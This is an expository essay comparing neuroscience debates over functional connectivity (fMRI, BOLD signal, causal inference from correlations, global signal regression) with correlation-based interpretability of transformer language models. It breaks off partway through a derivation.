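# What disputes over functional connectivity in the brain imply for interpreting AI models from correlations

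## Functional connectivity in the brain and its counterpart in language models

Functional connectivity is a statistical association, usually a correlation, between the activity of two parts of a brain. Since the mid-1990s, neuroscientists have used these correlations to map the human brain, often from scans of people at rest, and they have argued for almost as long about what the maps show. Two regions whose activity rises and falls together may influence each other, or both may be affected by a third region or the heartbeat. Some AI researchers now make the same kind of map for large language models by correlating the activity of a model's internal units while it processes text. Anyone with a model's files can record every unit and change any of them, which nobody can do with a living human brain. How much of the neuroscientists' dispute applies to language models depends on which problems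 come from brain scanning and which come from correlation itself.

### What functional MRI measures

Most of the brain maps are based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner divides the head into small cubes, or voxels, often about 3 millimetres on a side, and records one number for each voxel every second or two. Researchers then group the voxels into regions, using an anatomical atlas or the data themselves, and average the numbers within each region at each time point to get one time series per region.

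The scanner measures a blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen, weakens this signal once it has given up its oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, which alone would lower the signal. But blood flow to the area rises by more than oxygen use does, as Raichle, MacLeod and colleagues explained in *A default mode of brain function* (2001). The blood leaving the area is therefore richer in oxygen than before, and the signal rises. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured these changes separately in 40 people in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*. Where the BOLD signal rose during mental arithmetic, it rose by 0.37%, blood flow by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%.

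The BOLD signal depends on the gap between changes in blood flow and oxygen use, so it can fall when oxygen use rises. In a standard model, a 23% rise in oxygen use with a rise in blood flow of only about 5% lowers the BOLD signal by 1.3%. Epp and colleagues reported that in about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use had moved in the opposite direction. That figure is probably too high, because estimates of oxygen use vary so much between people that in roughly three-quarters of those voxels the average change does not differ reliably from zero. Where it does, BOLD increases almost always accompany higher oxygen use, and most of the mismatches are BOLD decreases.

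Even a BOLD signal with the right sign is a slow and partial measure of neural activity. It peaks about four to six seconds after the activity, and the delay differs between regions. According to the review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, it also tracks the input an area receives and processes locally more closely than the firing of the area's own neurons. Breathing, heartbeat and head movement add further fluctuations, which laboratories try to remove before computing correlations. Some laboratories also remove the global signal, which is the average of all regions, but this step is still disputed.

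### From time series to a graph

Let $x_i(t)$ be the activity of unit $i$ at moment $t$, and $\bar{x}_i$ its average over all $T$ moments. The Pearson correlation between units $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_i(t)-\bar{x}_i)(x_j(t)-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_i(t)-\bar{x}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_j(t)-\bar{x}_j)^2}}$$

The numerator is large when both units are above their averages at the same moments and below them at the same moments. The denominator divides out the size of each unit's fluctuations, so $r_{ij}$ always lies between −1 and 1. Swapping $i$ and $j$ doesn't change $r_{ij}$, so the correlation has no direction. It also doesn't depend on the order of events, because shuffling the moments in the same way for both units leaves $r_{ij}$ unchanged.

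The correlations between $N$ units form a symmetric table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Researchers can turn this table into a graph by linking every pair of units whose correlation exceeds a chosen threshold, as Sporns describes in *Brain connectivity* (2007). They can also keep the correlations as weights on the links.

Suppose six units fall into two trios, A, B, C and D, E, F. Units in the same trio correlate at 0.7 and units in different trios at 0.1, except A and D, which correlate at 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 gives two triangles joined by a single link. A and D then have degree 3, the number of their links, and the other four have degree 2. The trios are communities, groups of nodes with more links among themselves than to the rest. A and D look like hubs, nodes central to the network. Another measure, the participation coefficient, describes how evenly a node spreads its links over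 communities:

$$P_i = 1 - \sum_{s} \left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$, and $k_{is}$ is the number of its links that go to community $s$. This gives $1 - (2/3)^2 - (1/3)^2 \approx 0.44$ for A and 0 for B.

Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the link between A and D, so all six nodes have degree 2 and every participation coefficient is 0, even though the recordings are the same. With real data, researchers must also choose how to divide the nodes into communities, because nobody knows the communities in advance. The usual algorithms search for a division that puts more links inside communities than chance would, given each node's degree. Many divisions can score almost equally well, and one setting largely determines whether the algorithm returns a few big communities or many small ones.

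The vocabulary of graphs comes partly from the study of roads and cables, and some of it fits correlations badly. For example, a path from A through D to E in a wiring diagram is a route that a signal could take, but in a correlation graph it means only that A correlates with D and D with E.

### Three kinds of connectivity

Neuroscientists distinguish wiring, correlation and influence with a standard set of terms, which Sporns credits to a 1994 paper by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. *Structural connectivity* is the physical wiring, made up of synapses between neurons and bundles of nerve fibres between regions. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) defines *functional connectivity* as "the statistical dependence or mutual information between two neuronal systems" and *effective connectivity*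 as "the influence that one neural system exerts over another".

Functional and effective connectivity differ in what they relate, as well as in how strong a claim they make. Functional connectivity is a statistical relationship between measured responses, and a researcher can compute it without knowing what produced them. Effective connectivity, as Friston and colleagues use the term, is the influence that the hidden neuronal states behind those measurements have on one another. To estimate it, a researcher must specify a model of how the states affect one another and how they produce the signal, then fit that model to the data, so the estimate depends on the model chosen. Some methods, such as Granger causality, fall between the two. Granger causality tests whether the past of one series helps predict another, which adds a direction but still describes only the recordings.

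Structural connectivity is also hard to establish in living people. Researchers estimate it from the diffusion of water along nerve fibres, and Sporns notes that only invasive tracing can demonstrate a direct connection between two places. Even a complete wiring diagram would not be enough to explain function. Colombo and Weinberger's *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling* (2017) gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have long known the more than 7,000 connections between its 302 neurons, but they still can hardly predict what the worm will do. A language model's weights are a fuller diagram than the worm's because they include the exact strength of every connection, but they leave much the same gap between knowing the wiring and understanding its function.

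A significant correlation between two brain regions at rest establishes little, according to Reid, Headley and colleagues in *Advancing functional connectivity research from association to causation* (2019). Once head motion and similar disturbances are ruled out, it shows that the two regions interact, directly or through others and in an unknown direction, or that they share interactions with other regions, or both. Reid and colleagues still count this as progress, because it makes some causal arrangements more likely than others. They object to the standard definition of functional connectivity as a statistical association, arguing that it confuses the measurement with the causal interaction researchers want to learn about. Many researchers, they add, already write as if they had found causal interaction. That complaint is fair, but the standard definition has the advantage of keeping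 the measurement and the conclusion under separate names, and it remains the common usage.

### Correlated activity at rest

The first such map from fMRI covered the brain's motor areas. Biswal, Yetkin and colleagues (1995), in *Functional connectivity in the motor cortex of resting human brain*, used scans of hand movement to find the regions involved. They then took 512 images of the resting brain, one every 250 milliseconds. Slow fluctuations (below 0.1 hertz, or less than one cycle in ten seconds) rose and fell together in those regions, and also matched fluctuations in other areas involved in movement. The recording lasted 128 seconds, so it held a dozen such cycles at most, and the 512 images amount to far fewer than 512 independent observations.

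Many of Biswal's colleagues suspected an artefact. One senior investigator put the result down to letting graduate students design experiments, according to *Brain network mapping and glioma pathophysiology*. Biswal went on to rule out blood-vessel effects, breathing and head motion as the main drivers of the correlations, and acceptance grew. (Ruling them out as main drivers still left room for them as lesser ones.)

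Research on the default mode network, the best-known resting network, began with observed drops in brain activity rather than correlations. Researchers using positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer through the brain, repeatedly found that the same areas became less active when people turned to a demanding task, almost regardless of the task. One pooled analysis of nine studies with 132 participants showed the pattern clearly. But those areas might simply have been activated during the control condition. Raichle and colleagues tested this by measuring what fraction of the available oxygen each area extracted while people rested with their eyes closed. An activated area should extract an unusually low fraction. In two groups of 19 people, none of the areas in question differed significantly from the brain's average. Raichle's team concluded that the areas were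 at a baseline, and proposed that the brain has a "default mode" that it suspends during tasks.

Two years later, a team at Stanford found that the areas form a coherent network of interacting regions and named it the default mode network, as Nautilus' *What Your Brain Is Doing When You're Not Doing Anything* recounts. Further studies of correlations at rest picked out the same areas, and the network became the most studied of its kind. The evidence for it thus consists of two separate observations, a drop in activity during tasks and a correlation at rest, and neither implies the other. BOLD is also hardest to interpret when it shows the drop, since Epp and colleagues found mismatches between BOLD and oxygen use especially in this network.

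### Tokens in place of scans

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and each of its coordinates is a hidden dimension. The additions come from two kinds of block. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), work on one token at a time. In the commonest arrangement, and leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the vector $x_t$ of token $t$:

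$$a_t = x_t + \text{Attention}(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad x_t' = a_t + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,a_t)$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are tables of weights, which are numbers learned during training. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear; the simplest version turns negative values into zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,a_t)$ are the MLP neurons.

Some papers also use the word "neuron" for hidden dimensions, which can cause confusion. An MLP neuron has its own input weights and output, whereas a hidden dimension holds the sum of what all the earlier blocks have added to that coordinate. A researcher could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with the same outputs but different correlations between its hidden dimensions.

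As a language model processes a text, each hidden dimension takes one value per token, and these values in order form a series. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deliberately adapted a method from brain imaging to these series. They computed the Pearson correlations between the hidden dimensions of a layer over texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens and treated the resulting matrix as the layer's functional connectivity. They also removed weak correlations, as brain researchers do.

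The matrices get large. Pythia-160M, a small open model, has 768 hidden dimensions, so its matrix has about 0.6 million entries per layer. Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 dimensions and more than 26 million entries per layer. Each pair of dimensions appears twice, so the larger matrix holds about 13 million distinct correlations. These are computed from at most 5.2 million recorded numbers (5,120 dimensions times 1,024 tokens), so many of them must depend on one another.

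Tokens also differ from moments in a brain, where a region's activity at one moment affects its activity at the next. When a transformer processes a given text, a layer's output at token 50 has no effect on the same layer's output at token 51, because attention carries information from earlier tokens only into later layers. The hidden dimensions in a layer's output also don't affect each other at the same token. In a correlation graph of a single layer, therefore, no unit directly affects another, and the correlations come from the text and the earlier layers.

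### Recording a model and changing it

Correlational interpretability means inferring what parts of an AI model do from recorded activations, without changing them. Correlation graphs are one tool for it. Another is independent component analysis (ICA), which starts from the whole table of recordings $X$, with a row for each unit and a column for each moment, and approximates it as a product:

$$X \approx AS$$

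Each row of $S$ is the time course of one component, and $A$ contains how strongly each component contributes to each unit. The algorithm chooses components that are as statistically independent as possible. Brain researchers usually look for independence across locations instead of across time, and interpret the resulting maps as networks. Friston and colleagues list ICA among the methods for functional connectivity, which is correct because ICA uses only statistical dependence in the recordings.

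A probe is a small predictor trained on recordings, such as a linear regression that estimates a place's longitude from a model's activations on text about it. Most probes take activations as input, while those of Zheng and colleagues take the correlation matrix. An accurate probe shows that the recordings contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Interventions test whether a model uses a unit's activity. In ablation, a researcher sets the unit's activity to zero, or to its average over many texts, and checks what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, the researcher replaces a unit's activity on one input with its activity on another. For example, a model might complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher then runs it again on the same words, but inserts the values that some units had on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer moves towards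 "Rome", those units influenced it, at least for this pair of sentences.

Researchers can also intervene on healthy human brains, but only imprecisely. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) excites a patch of cortex through the skull with a magnetic pulse. Sporns cites an experiment that used scalp electrodes to record the response and found that the effects of a pulse spread much less far in non-REM sleep than in waking. Each pulse reaches a great many neurons at once, and nobody can use TMS to give a chosen group of cells the activity they had a minute earlier.

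| | Human brain in a scanner | Language model with available weights |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Blood oxygen, every second or so, in voxels that each pool hundreds of thousands of neurons | Every activation, at every layer and token |
| Read the wiring | Estimates of large fibre bundles | Every weight, exactly |
| Repeat | The same task, in a person whose attention, breathing and posture have changed | The same input, with the same activations apart from rounding |
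| Change | A patch of cortex, briefly, from outside the skull | Any unit or weight, to any value, and back again |

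## Mathematical arguments about inferring connections from correlations

A better scanner would answer some objections to maps of functional connectivity. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, raised one that would remain even with a perfect scanner if it recorded only part of the brain's activity. Unrecorded neurons vastly outnumber recorded ones and also influence them, so any correlation between two recorded signals is consistent with infinitely many accounts of what influences what. In Mehler and Kording's sense, A influences B if changing A from outside would change B.

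### One correlation, many causal models

Suppose an unrecorded unit C feeds two recorded units, A and B, each of which adds some noise of its own:

$$A = C + e_A, \qquad B = C + e_B$$

A and B each equal C plus a separate noise term. C has variance 1, each noise term has variance 0.25, and all three are independent with mean zero. A and B then each have variance 1.25, and their covariance is 1 because they share only C. Their correlation is therefore $1/1.25 = 0.8$, even though there is no connection between them.

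A researcher who observes A at 2 should expect B at about $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, since a high A suggests a high C. If the researcher instead forces A to 2, say with an electrode, C doesn't change and neither does B, which still averages 0. In the notation of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory,

$$E[B \mid A=2] = 1.6, \qquad E[B \mid do(A=2)] = 0$$

The same correlation also fits models in which A does affect B. Let A have a direct effect of size $\beta$, and adjust C's effect to match:

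$$B = \beta A + (1-1.25\beta)\,C + e'_B$$

The covariance of A and B is $1.25\beta + (1 - 1.25\beta) = 1$, as before. B's variance also stays at 1.25 if $e'_B$ has variance $0.25+0.5\beta-0.3125\beta^2$. Because a variance can't be negative, $\beta$ can be anything from −0.4 to 2. All of these models give a correlation of 0.8, although raising A by one unit lowers B by 0.4 in one of them and raises it by 2 in another. If the noise is normally distributed, all other statistics of A and B are also the same across the models, so neither more data nor a better measure can tell them apart.

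Recording C can. The partial correlation between A and B is what remains of their correlation after removing the part of each that C predicts linearly:

$$r_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

In the original model, A and B each correlate with C at $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.894$. The product of these correlations, 0.8, equals the correlation between A and B, so the partial correlation is zero, as it should be. But this works only if the recording of C is accurate. Adding measurement noise of variance 0.25 to the recording lowers its correlations with A and B to 0.8. The partial correlation is then $(0.8-0.64)/(1-0.64) \approx 0.44$, which is sizeable even though A and B are not connected.

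### Far more hidden units than recorded ones

In a brain, C stands for an enormous number of neurons. An electrode study may record a few hundred cells, each of which receives input from many unrecorded ones, and Mehler and Kording see no reason to think that the recorded cells matter more than the rest. A scanner covers the whole brain but measures only summed activity, and many different patterns of neural activity give the same sum.

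They put this into algebra with a deliberately simple brain, in which the activity of all $N$ neurons at one moment is a linear function of their activity at the moment before:

$$x_t = W x_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad y_t = M x_t$$

$W$ contains the true influences, and $M$ turns the activity of $N$ neurons into $K$ recorded signals. The correlations between successive recordings are then, up to scaling,

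$$R = M\,W\,V\,M^{\top}$$

where $V$ is the covariance matrix of all the neurons. $W$ has $N^2$ unknown entries and $R$ supplies $K^2$ numbers, which leaves a space of $N^2-K^2$ dimensions in which every $W$ produces the same $R$. For 300 signals from a million neurons, the recording supplies 90,000 numbers towards a trillion unknowns. Scanning more people doesn't reduce the number of unknowns.

One could reply that brain regions might have laws of their own that don't require knowing about single neurons, just as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following its molecules. Mehler and Kording answer that a gas molecule collides with whatever is nearby, while a neuron has particular partners, so an average can discard what matters. They admit that whether averages are enough for the brain is an open question. They also consider that brain activity might vary in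 only a few independent ways, so that a few signals would capture nearly all of it. That would make activity easier to predict, but the many neurons behind each shared pattern would still be common inputs to one another.

Hidden causes can even reverse the sign of a relationship, an effect called Simpson's paradox. In Mehler and Kording's example, a brain switches between two states of attention. Neuron A is very active and B quiet in one state, and the reverse holds in the other, although A excites B throughout. To put numbers on it, let the state $s$ be +1 or −1 equally often, with

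$$A = 2s + e_A, \qquad B = 0.5A - 3s + e_B$$

and noise of variance 1. Within either state, A and B correlate at 0.45, and raising A by one unit raises B by half a unit. Over the whole recording they correlate at −0.68. A researcher who doesn't know about the two states would conclude that A inhibits B.

The mathematics shows that a correlation can't identify its cause when hidden inputs are possible, but not how large those inputs are between, say, two regions of the cortex. Mehler and Kording argue that hidden inputs should be orders of magnitude larger than the recorded influences, but they infer this from the number of neurons rather than from a measurement. Their inference seems reasonable for a few hundred cells but weaker for averages over the whole cortex.

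### When recordings are enough

Researchers can sometimes work out the effect of an intervention without performing one. The best-known condition is the back-door criterion. A back-door path between A and B is any chain of causal links, in whatever directions, that starts with an arrow pointing into A. In the first example it is A ← C → B. A set of recorded variables $S$ meets the criterion if it contains nothing that A influences and blocks every back-door path. Then

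$$P(B \mid do(A=a)) = \sum_s P(B \mid A=a, S=s)\,P(S=s)$$

In words, the researcher sorts the recordings into groups with the same value of $S$, looks at B for a given value of A within each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by how common it is. C is a sufficient choice of $S$ in the first example, and the state of attention is sufficient in the second.

Controlling for another variable can make unconnected units look connected. Suppose A and B are independent, each with variance 1, and both feed a third unit, $D = A + B + \text{noise}$, with noise of variance 1. The ordinary correlation between A and B is zero, but their partial correlation given D is −0.5, because if D is average and A is high, B is probably low. Statisticians call D a collider. Reid and colleagues suggest discarding any link that appears in the partial correlations but not in the ordinary ones. They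 note that this fails if A and B also share an input, since the ordinary correlation is then present as well.

Pearl's front-door criterion instead requires recording everything that carries A's influence to B, and some further conditions must also hold. Mehler and Kording point out that either set would contain millions of neurons for typical questions about the brain.

Algorithms that try to recover a whole network from recordings usually assume causal sufficiency, meaning that the recorded variables include every common cause of any two of them. Without that assumption, they can return only a family of possible networks, and if any pair might have a hidden common cause, the family includes every network. Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling are more elaborate than a correlation, but they can also give wrong results when there are hidden common inputs. Mehler and Kording accept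 that the problem can be avoided if recordings are fast and connections are sparse, because only a direct connection can then be quick enough to explain a response that follows almost at once. fMRI is much too slow for this.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a more general proof that, for almost all causal models, observations leave the effects of interventions undetermined. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information is missing in a particular family of models with $n$ variables. A complete description of what an observer would see can have a fixed length, while a description of what interventions would do needs a number of bits proportional to $n^2$. Even infinite observational data wouldn't close this gap. The family is a worst case, but the number of possible connections also grows as $n^2$, as in Mehler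 and Kording's count.

### Replies from neuroscience and philosophy

Reid and colleagues argue that even an ambiguous correlation is progress, and they cite Mehler and Kording as opponents of this view. The best example in favour of the view involves a missing correlation. If A and B each correlate with D but not with each other, D is unlikely to be their common input or a relay between them, since either would make A and B correlate. A and B probably both influence D, so this pattern of correlations suggests the direction of both connections.

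This inference is sound if no hidden input feeds the three regions and no effects cancel out. Finding a correlation is less informative, because the brain is so densely connected that some interaction or shared input was nearly certain before the scan. So Reid's team is right that correlations rule out some models, but as Mehler and Kording point out, the remaining models can predict different effects of stimulating A.

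Reid's team also recommends replacing ordinary correlations with partial ones, which take every other recorded region into account. The usual calculation inverts the covariance matrix to get the precision matrix $P$, and then

$$r_{ij\cdot \text{rest}} = \frac{-P_{ij}}{\sqrt{P_{ii}P_{jj}}}$$

The result is mostly noise when there are hundreds of regions and the scan is short. Peterson, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*, tested several ways of stabilising it. The most successful was the graphical lasso, which adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_{i\neq j}|P_{ij}|$ while estimating $P$, so that weakly supported entries become exactly zero. The team chose the size of the penalty by checking how well the estimates predicted held-out parts of each scan.

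They compared the methods on resting scans of 236 people, with 360 cortical regions and two sessions of nearly 13 minutes each. They repeated the main tests on another 236 people and also simulated 50 networks with known links. The table gives correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| | Ordinary correlation | Partial correlation | Graphical lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, first and second session | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
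| Match with estimated nerve fibres, group average | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Match with estimated nerve fibres, one person | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Match with the true links, one simulated session | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Predicted and actual age | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Partial correlations agree better with nerve fibres than ordinary correlations do. The graphical lasso keeps most of that improvement and is far more stable than partial correlation. It also removes much of the effect of head movement. 56% of the ordinary correlations varied significantly with how much people moved, compared with 0.01% of the lasso's links, or about 3% of those it hadn't set to zero. Ordinary correlations predict age just as well, though, which makes sense because a useful predictor doesn't have to be a direct connection.

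In the dispute with Mehler and Kording, the simulations are weaker evidence than the scans, because every simulated node had its own independent noise and the researchers recorded every node, which guaranteed causal sufficiency. The match with nerve fibres comes from real brains, where causal sufficiency doesn't hold, so it is good evidence that partial correlation removes many false links. Even so, a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in fibre strength unexplained. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common inputs can still create false links, and they recommend adding the regions below the cortex that their analysis left out. These include the thalamus, which sends signals to nearly all of the cortex and is an obvious candidate for C.

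Partial correlation can also remove too much. Reid and colleagues warn in their supplementary material that it often reduces an interaction among several regions to a single pair, so they use ordinary correlation in their worked example.

A preprint from the same year, *Resting-State fMRI and the Risk of Overinterpretation*, restates the causal criticism using simulations. It adds that noise and differences in blood-vessel responses can create, suppress or reverse the correlations themselves. Large samples don't solve either problem, and the preprint warns especially against causal interpretations in clinical research.

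Philosophers also disagree about whether functional connectivity can explain anything. Carl Craver and James Woodward have doubted that it can, because the nodes are regions that researchers drew by convention and the links are only correlations. Kostić and Khalifa, in *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?*, call this the "Wrong Stuff Objection" and reject it. They argue that the critics consider only nodes and links, while scientists explain things with properties of the whole network, such as its hubs or its average connectivity. They also argue that a correlation can be part of what explains something without being the explanatory relation itself.

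One of Kostić and Khalifa's cases is a group of brain regions that become active when people reason about someone else's false belief, and whose activity is strongly correlated both during the task and at rest. They take these regions to be "functionally joined", meaning that the regions carry out this ability together but do not necessarily influence one another. To support this, they claim that people would have done worse at the task if the functional connectivity had been weaker. Part of the evidence is that people who have trouble with such reasoning tend to have different connectivity.

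The philosophical point is good, but the evidence is vulnerable to the argument about common input. If the common input C weakens, the correlation between A and B falls, and so does any ability that depends on C, even if the correlation contributes nothing to that ability. To show that the connectivity matters, a researcher would have to change it without changing C, which is again an intervention.

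### A network with every unit recorded

Complete recording would change the algebra. If $M$ leaves nothing out, then $R = WV$, and a researcher can solve for the wiring:

$$W = R\,V^{-1}$$

Mehler and Kording accept that complete recordings could reveal the interactions between neurons if the neurons are noisy and researchers know how they respond to their inputs, but they expect the problem to remain very hard in large networks. In one simulation they describe, leaving out 20% of the neurons cut the accuracy of the reconstruction from 100% to 70% (guessing would give 50%).

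A language model with available weights meets the first condition better than any brain. Researchers can record every unit, and they have the text, which is the only outside input. They also know the direction of influence, because activity passes only from earlier layers to later ones. If a unit in layer 5 correlates with one in layer 9, the layer 9 unit can't have influenced the layer 5 unit on the same text. In a brain, even complete data on which variables are independent of which others can leave the direction of influence unknown, because many different graphs imply the same independences, as *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains.

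Units in a language model still share common input, because they all respond to the same text. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same structure as A, B and C. Suppose the activations of some layer accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. Earlier layers may represent something else about the request that affects both those activations and the refusal, in which case changing the activations might not affect the refusal. Simpson's paradox can also occur. Two units might correlate positively within prose and within code, yet negatively over a mixture of the two.

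Here, by contrast, the common inputs are on record, but controlling for them is not enough, because that requires noise that a language model lacks. Beckers (2025) points out in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in word choice, is zero, a model is at least approximately a deterministic function from prompt to output. At higher temperatures, the software picks each new token at random, using the probabilities the network calculated. This changes the text that follows, but the activations on any given text stay the same apart from rounding.

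To see why this matters, take the noise out of the first example. Let C be a unit in an earlier layer, with

$$A = C, \qquad B = \beta A + (1-\beta)\,C$$

Now A, B and C are equal on every token, whatever $\beta$ is, so the recordings are identical whether B copies A, copies C directly, or mixes the two in any proportion. Among tokens with the same value of C, neither A nor B varies, so the partial correlation between A and B given C is zero divided by zero. Forcing A to zero reveals $\beta$, because B then equals $(1-\beta)C$.

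The back-door formula fails for the same reason. C meets the back-door criterion because it blocks the only back-door path, but the formula also requires the distribution of B when, for example, A is 2 and C is 1, and that combination never occurs. The method requires A to vary sometimes while its causes stay the same. This happens in a brain because neurons are noisy, but in a deterministic network a unit's inputs completely determine its value.

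Algorithms that search for causal networks can go badly wrong when one variable is an exact function of another. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, so a standard method, the PC algorithm, deletes the link between Y and Z. It also deletes any link between X and Z, because those two are independent given Y. Z ends up with no links, although Y causes it. Some methods look for exact relations first, but *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) notes that the earlier ones still recover the network only up to a class of equivalent graphs. Biswas and Shlizerman (2022), in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*, state the theorem that lets researchers infer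 a network from such independences. For continuous variables, it requires a positive density, which means roughly that no combination of values is impossible. The theorem therefore excludes exact functions, which make most combinations impossible.

Controlling for a common cause can fail without the researcher noticing, because partial correlations usually remove only linear effects and a transformer's layers are nonlinear. Suppose A and B both equal $C^2$, with C distributed symmetrically around zero. C has no linear correlation with either of them, so controlling for it removes nothing. The partial correlation between A and B is 1, even though there is no connection between them.

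A researcher who holds fixed the other units in A's own layer, at the same token and all previous ones, instead of the earlier layers, will still almost never find two cases that differ only in A. Those units block every back-door path from A to the next layer, and the network doesn't compute A from them, but the exact values of thousands of units nearly always identify the text, and the text determines A. Regression doesn't need such cases, because it assumes a form for the relationship and combines evidence from different texts. If a step in the network were linear, $W = RV^{-1}$ would give its weights exactly, provided that $V$ has an inverse. With 5,120 hidden dimensions and 1,024 tokens it doesn't, though more text could fix that, and running more text through a model is much easier than scanning a brain for longer. For a nonlinear step, the answer is only as good as the assumed form.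 The model's files already contain the true weights, and a researcher who wants to know what changing A would do can change it and run the model.

### Effects that cancel

So far the danger has been correlation without connection. The opposite also happens. Suppose A excites B directly and also excites D, which inhibits B equally strongly:

$$D = A + e_D, \qquad B = A - D + e_B$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $B = e_B - e_D$, which doesn't contain A. A and B are therefore uncorrelated, even though A has a full-strength connection to B. If A and both noise terms have variance 1, the partial correlation between A and B given D is 0.58, so recording D reveals the connection. In a deterministic network, $e_D$ and $e_B$ are zero, so D always equals A, B is always zero, and the recordings contain no evidence of the connection from A to B.

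Changing A alone doesn't reveal its effect on B either, because D changes too and cancels the effect. The researcher has to change A while holding D at its original value, and then B changes by the same amount as A. Other parts of a network may likewise compensate when a researcher removes a unit, making an important unit appear useless.

Discovery algorithms generally assume that such cancellation doesn't occur, an assumption called faithfulness. Exact cancellation would almost never happen if connection strengths were random, but in brains and language models they aren't. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at a constant temperature, so the temperature indoors barely correlates with the temperature outside even though heat passes through the walls. Training could produce something similar in a language model if a later layer learned to erase what an earlier one had written to the residual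 stream. The cancellation needn't be exact to hide a connection, since with limited data a weak correlation looks the same as none.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives another way that a real link can go unnoticed. Let A and C be independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let B be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. B is then 1 half the time whether A is 0 or 1, so A and B are uncorrelated. Yet changing A while leaving C alone always changes B.

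## Global signal regression: its algebra and its effect on data

Some common inputs to brain scans are undisputed, such as breathing and heartbeat. Many laboratories try to remove them all at once by global signal regression. They average the activity of all voxels at each moment to get the global signal, then subtract from each voxel the part that this signal predicts linearly. This procedure produces negative correlations whatever the data, and neuroscientists have argued since 2009 about which of them reflect the brain.

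The dispute grew out of *The human brain is intrinsically organized into dynamic, anticorrelated functional networks* (Fox, Corbetta and colleagues, 2005), which described two "diametrically opposed" networks in people at rest. One consists of regions that tasks usually activate, and the other of regions that tasks usually deactivate, chiefly the default mode network. When activity in one network rose, activity in the other tended to fall. The result was appealing because it matched the networks' opposite responses to tasks. But the team had removed the global signal before computing the correlations, and hadn't examined how that step affects their sign.

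### What the global signal contains

Without correction, most correlations in a resting scan are positive. Hayasaka (2013), in *Functional connectivity networks with and without global signal correction*, attributes this to a signal $G$ present in every voxel, which acts as a common input, like C in the earlier example, and makes otherwise independent voxels correlate positively. In scans of ten resting people, Hayasaka found an average correlation of 0.086 after correcting only for head movement. Also removing the average signals of the white matter and the fluid-filled ventricles lowered it to 0.050, and removing the whole brain's average instead brought it almost exactly to zero.

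Much of $G$ does not come from neurons. *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (Murphy and Fox, 2017) lists head movement, heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and carbon dioxide in the blood, all of which can change the BOLD signal across the brain. *Correcting for Blood Arrival Time in Global Mean Regression* (Erdoğan, Tong and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the global signal consists mainly of slow oscillations travelling with the blood. If so, the oscillations reach different regions at different times, and a single average does not fit any region exactly.

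Some of $G$ comes from neurons. Murphy and Fox cite recordings from monkeys in which electrical activity at one site in the cortex correlated with the fMRI signal across nearly all of it. Caffeine shrinks the global signal and increases signs of alertness in scalp recordings. The global signal also differs between people in ways that relate to their psychology. *Topography and behavioral relevance of the global signal in the human brain* (2019) links its distribution across regions to positive and negative life outcomes, and *Global cortical arousal effects in fMRI* (2026) links it to anxiety, mostly in parts of the default mode network. The neural and non-neural sources of $G$ are hard to separate because some influences, such as carbon dioxide, affect both blood vessels and neurons. Murphy and Fox think that separating them using fMRI data alone may be impossible.

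### Why regression forces negative values

Murphy, Birn and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations*, first showed that the negative values are a mathematical necessity. Let $x_i(t)$ be the activity of voxel $i$, with its average over time already subtracted. Regression replaces it with the residual $e_i(t)$:

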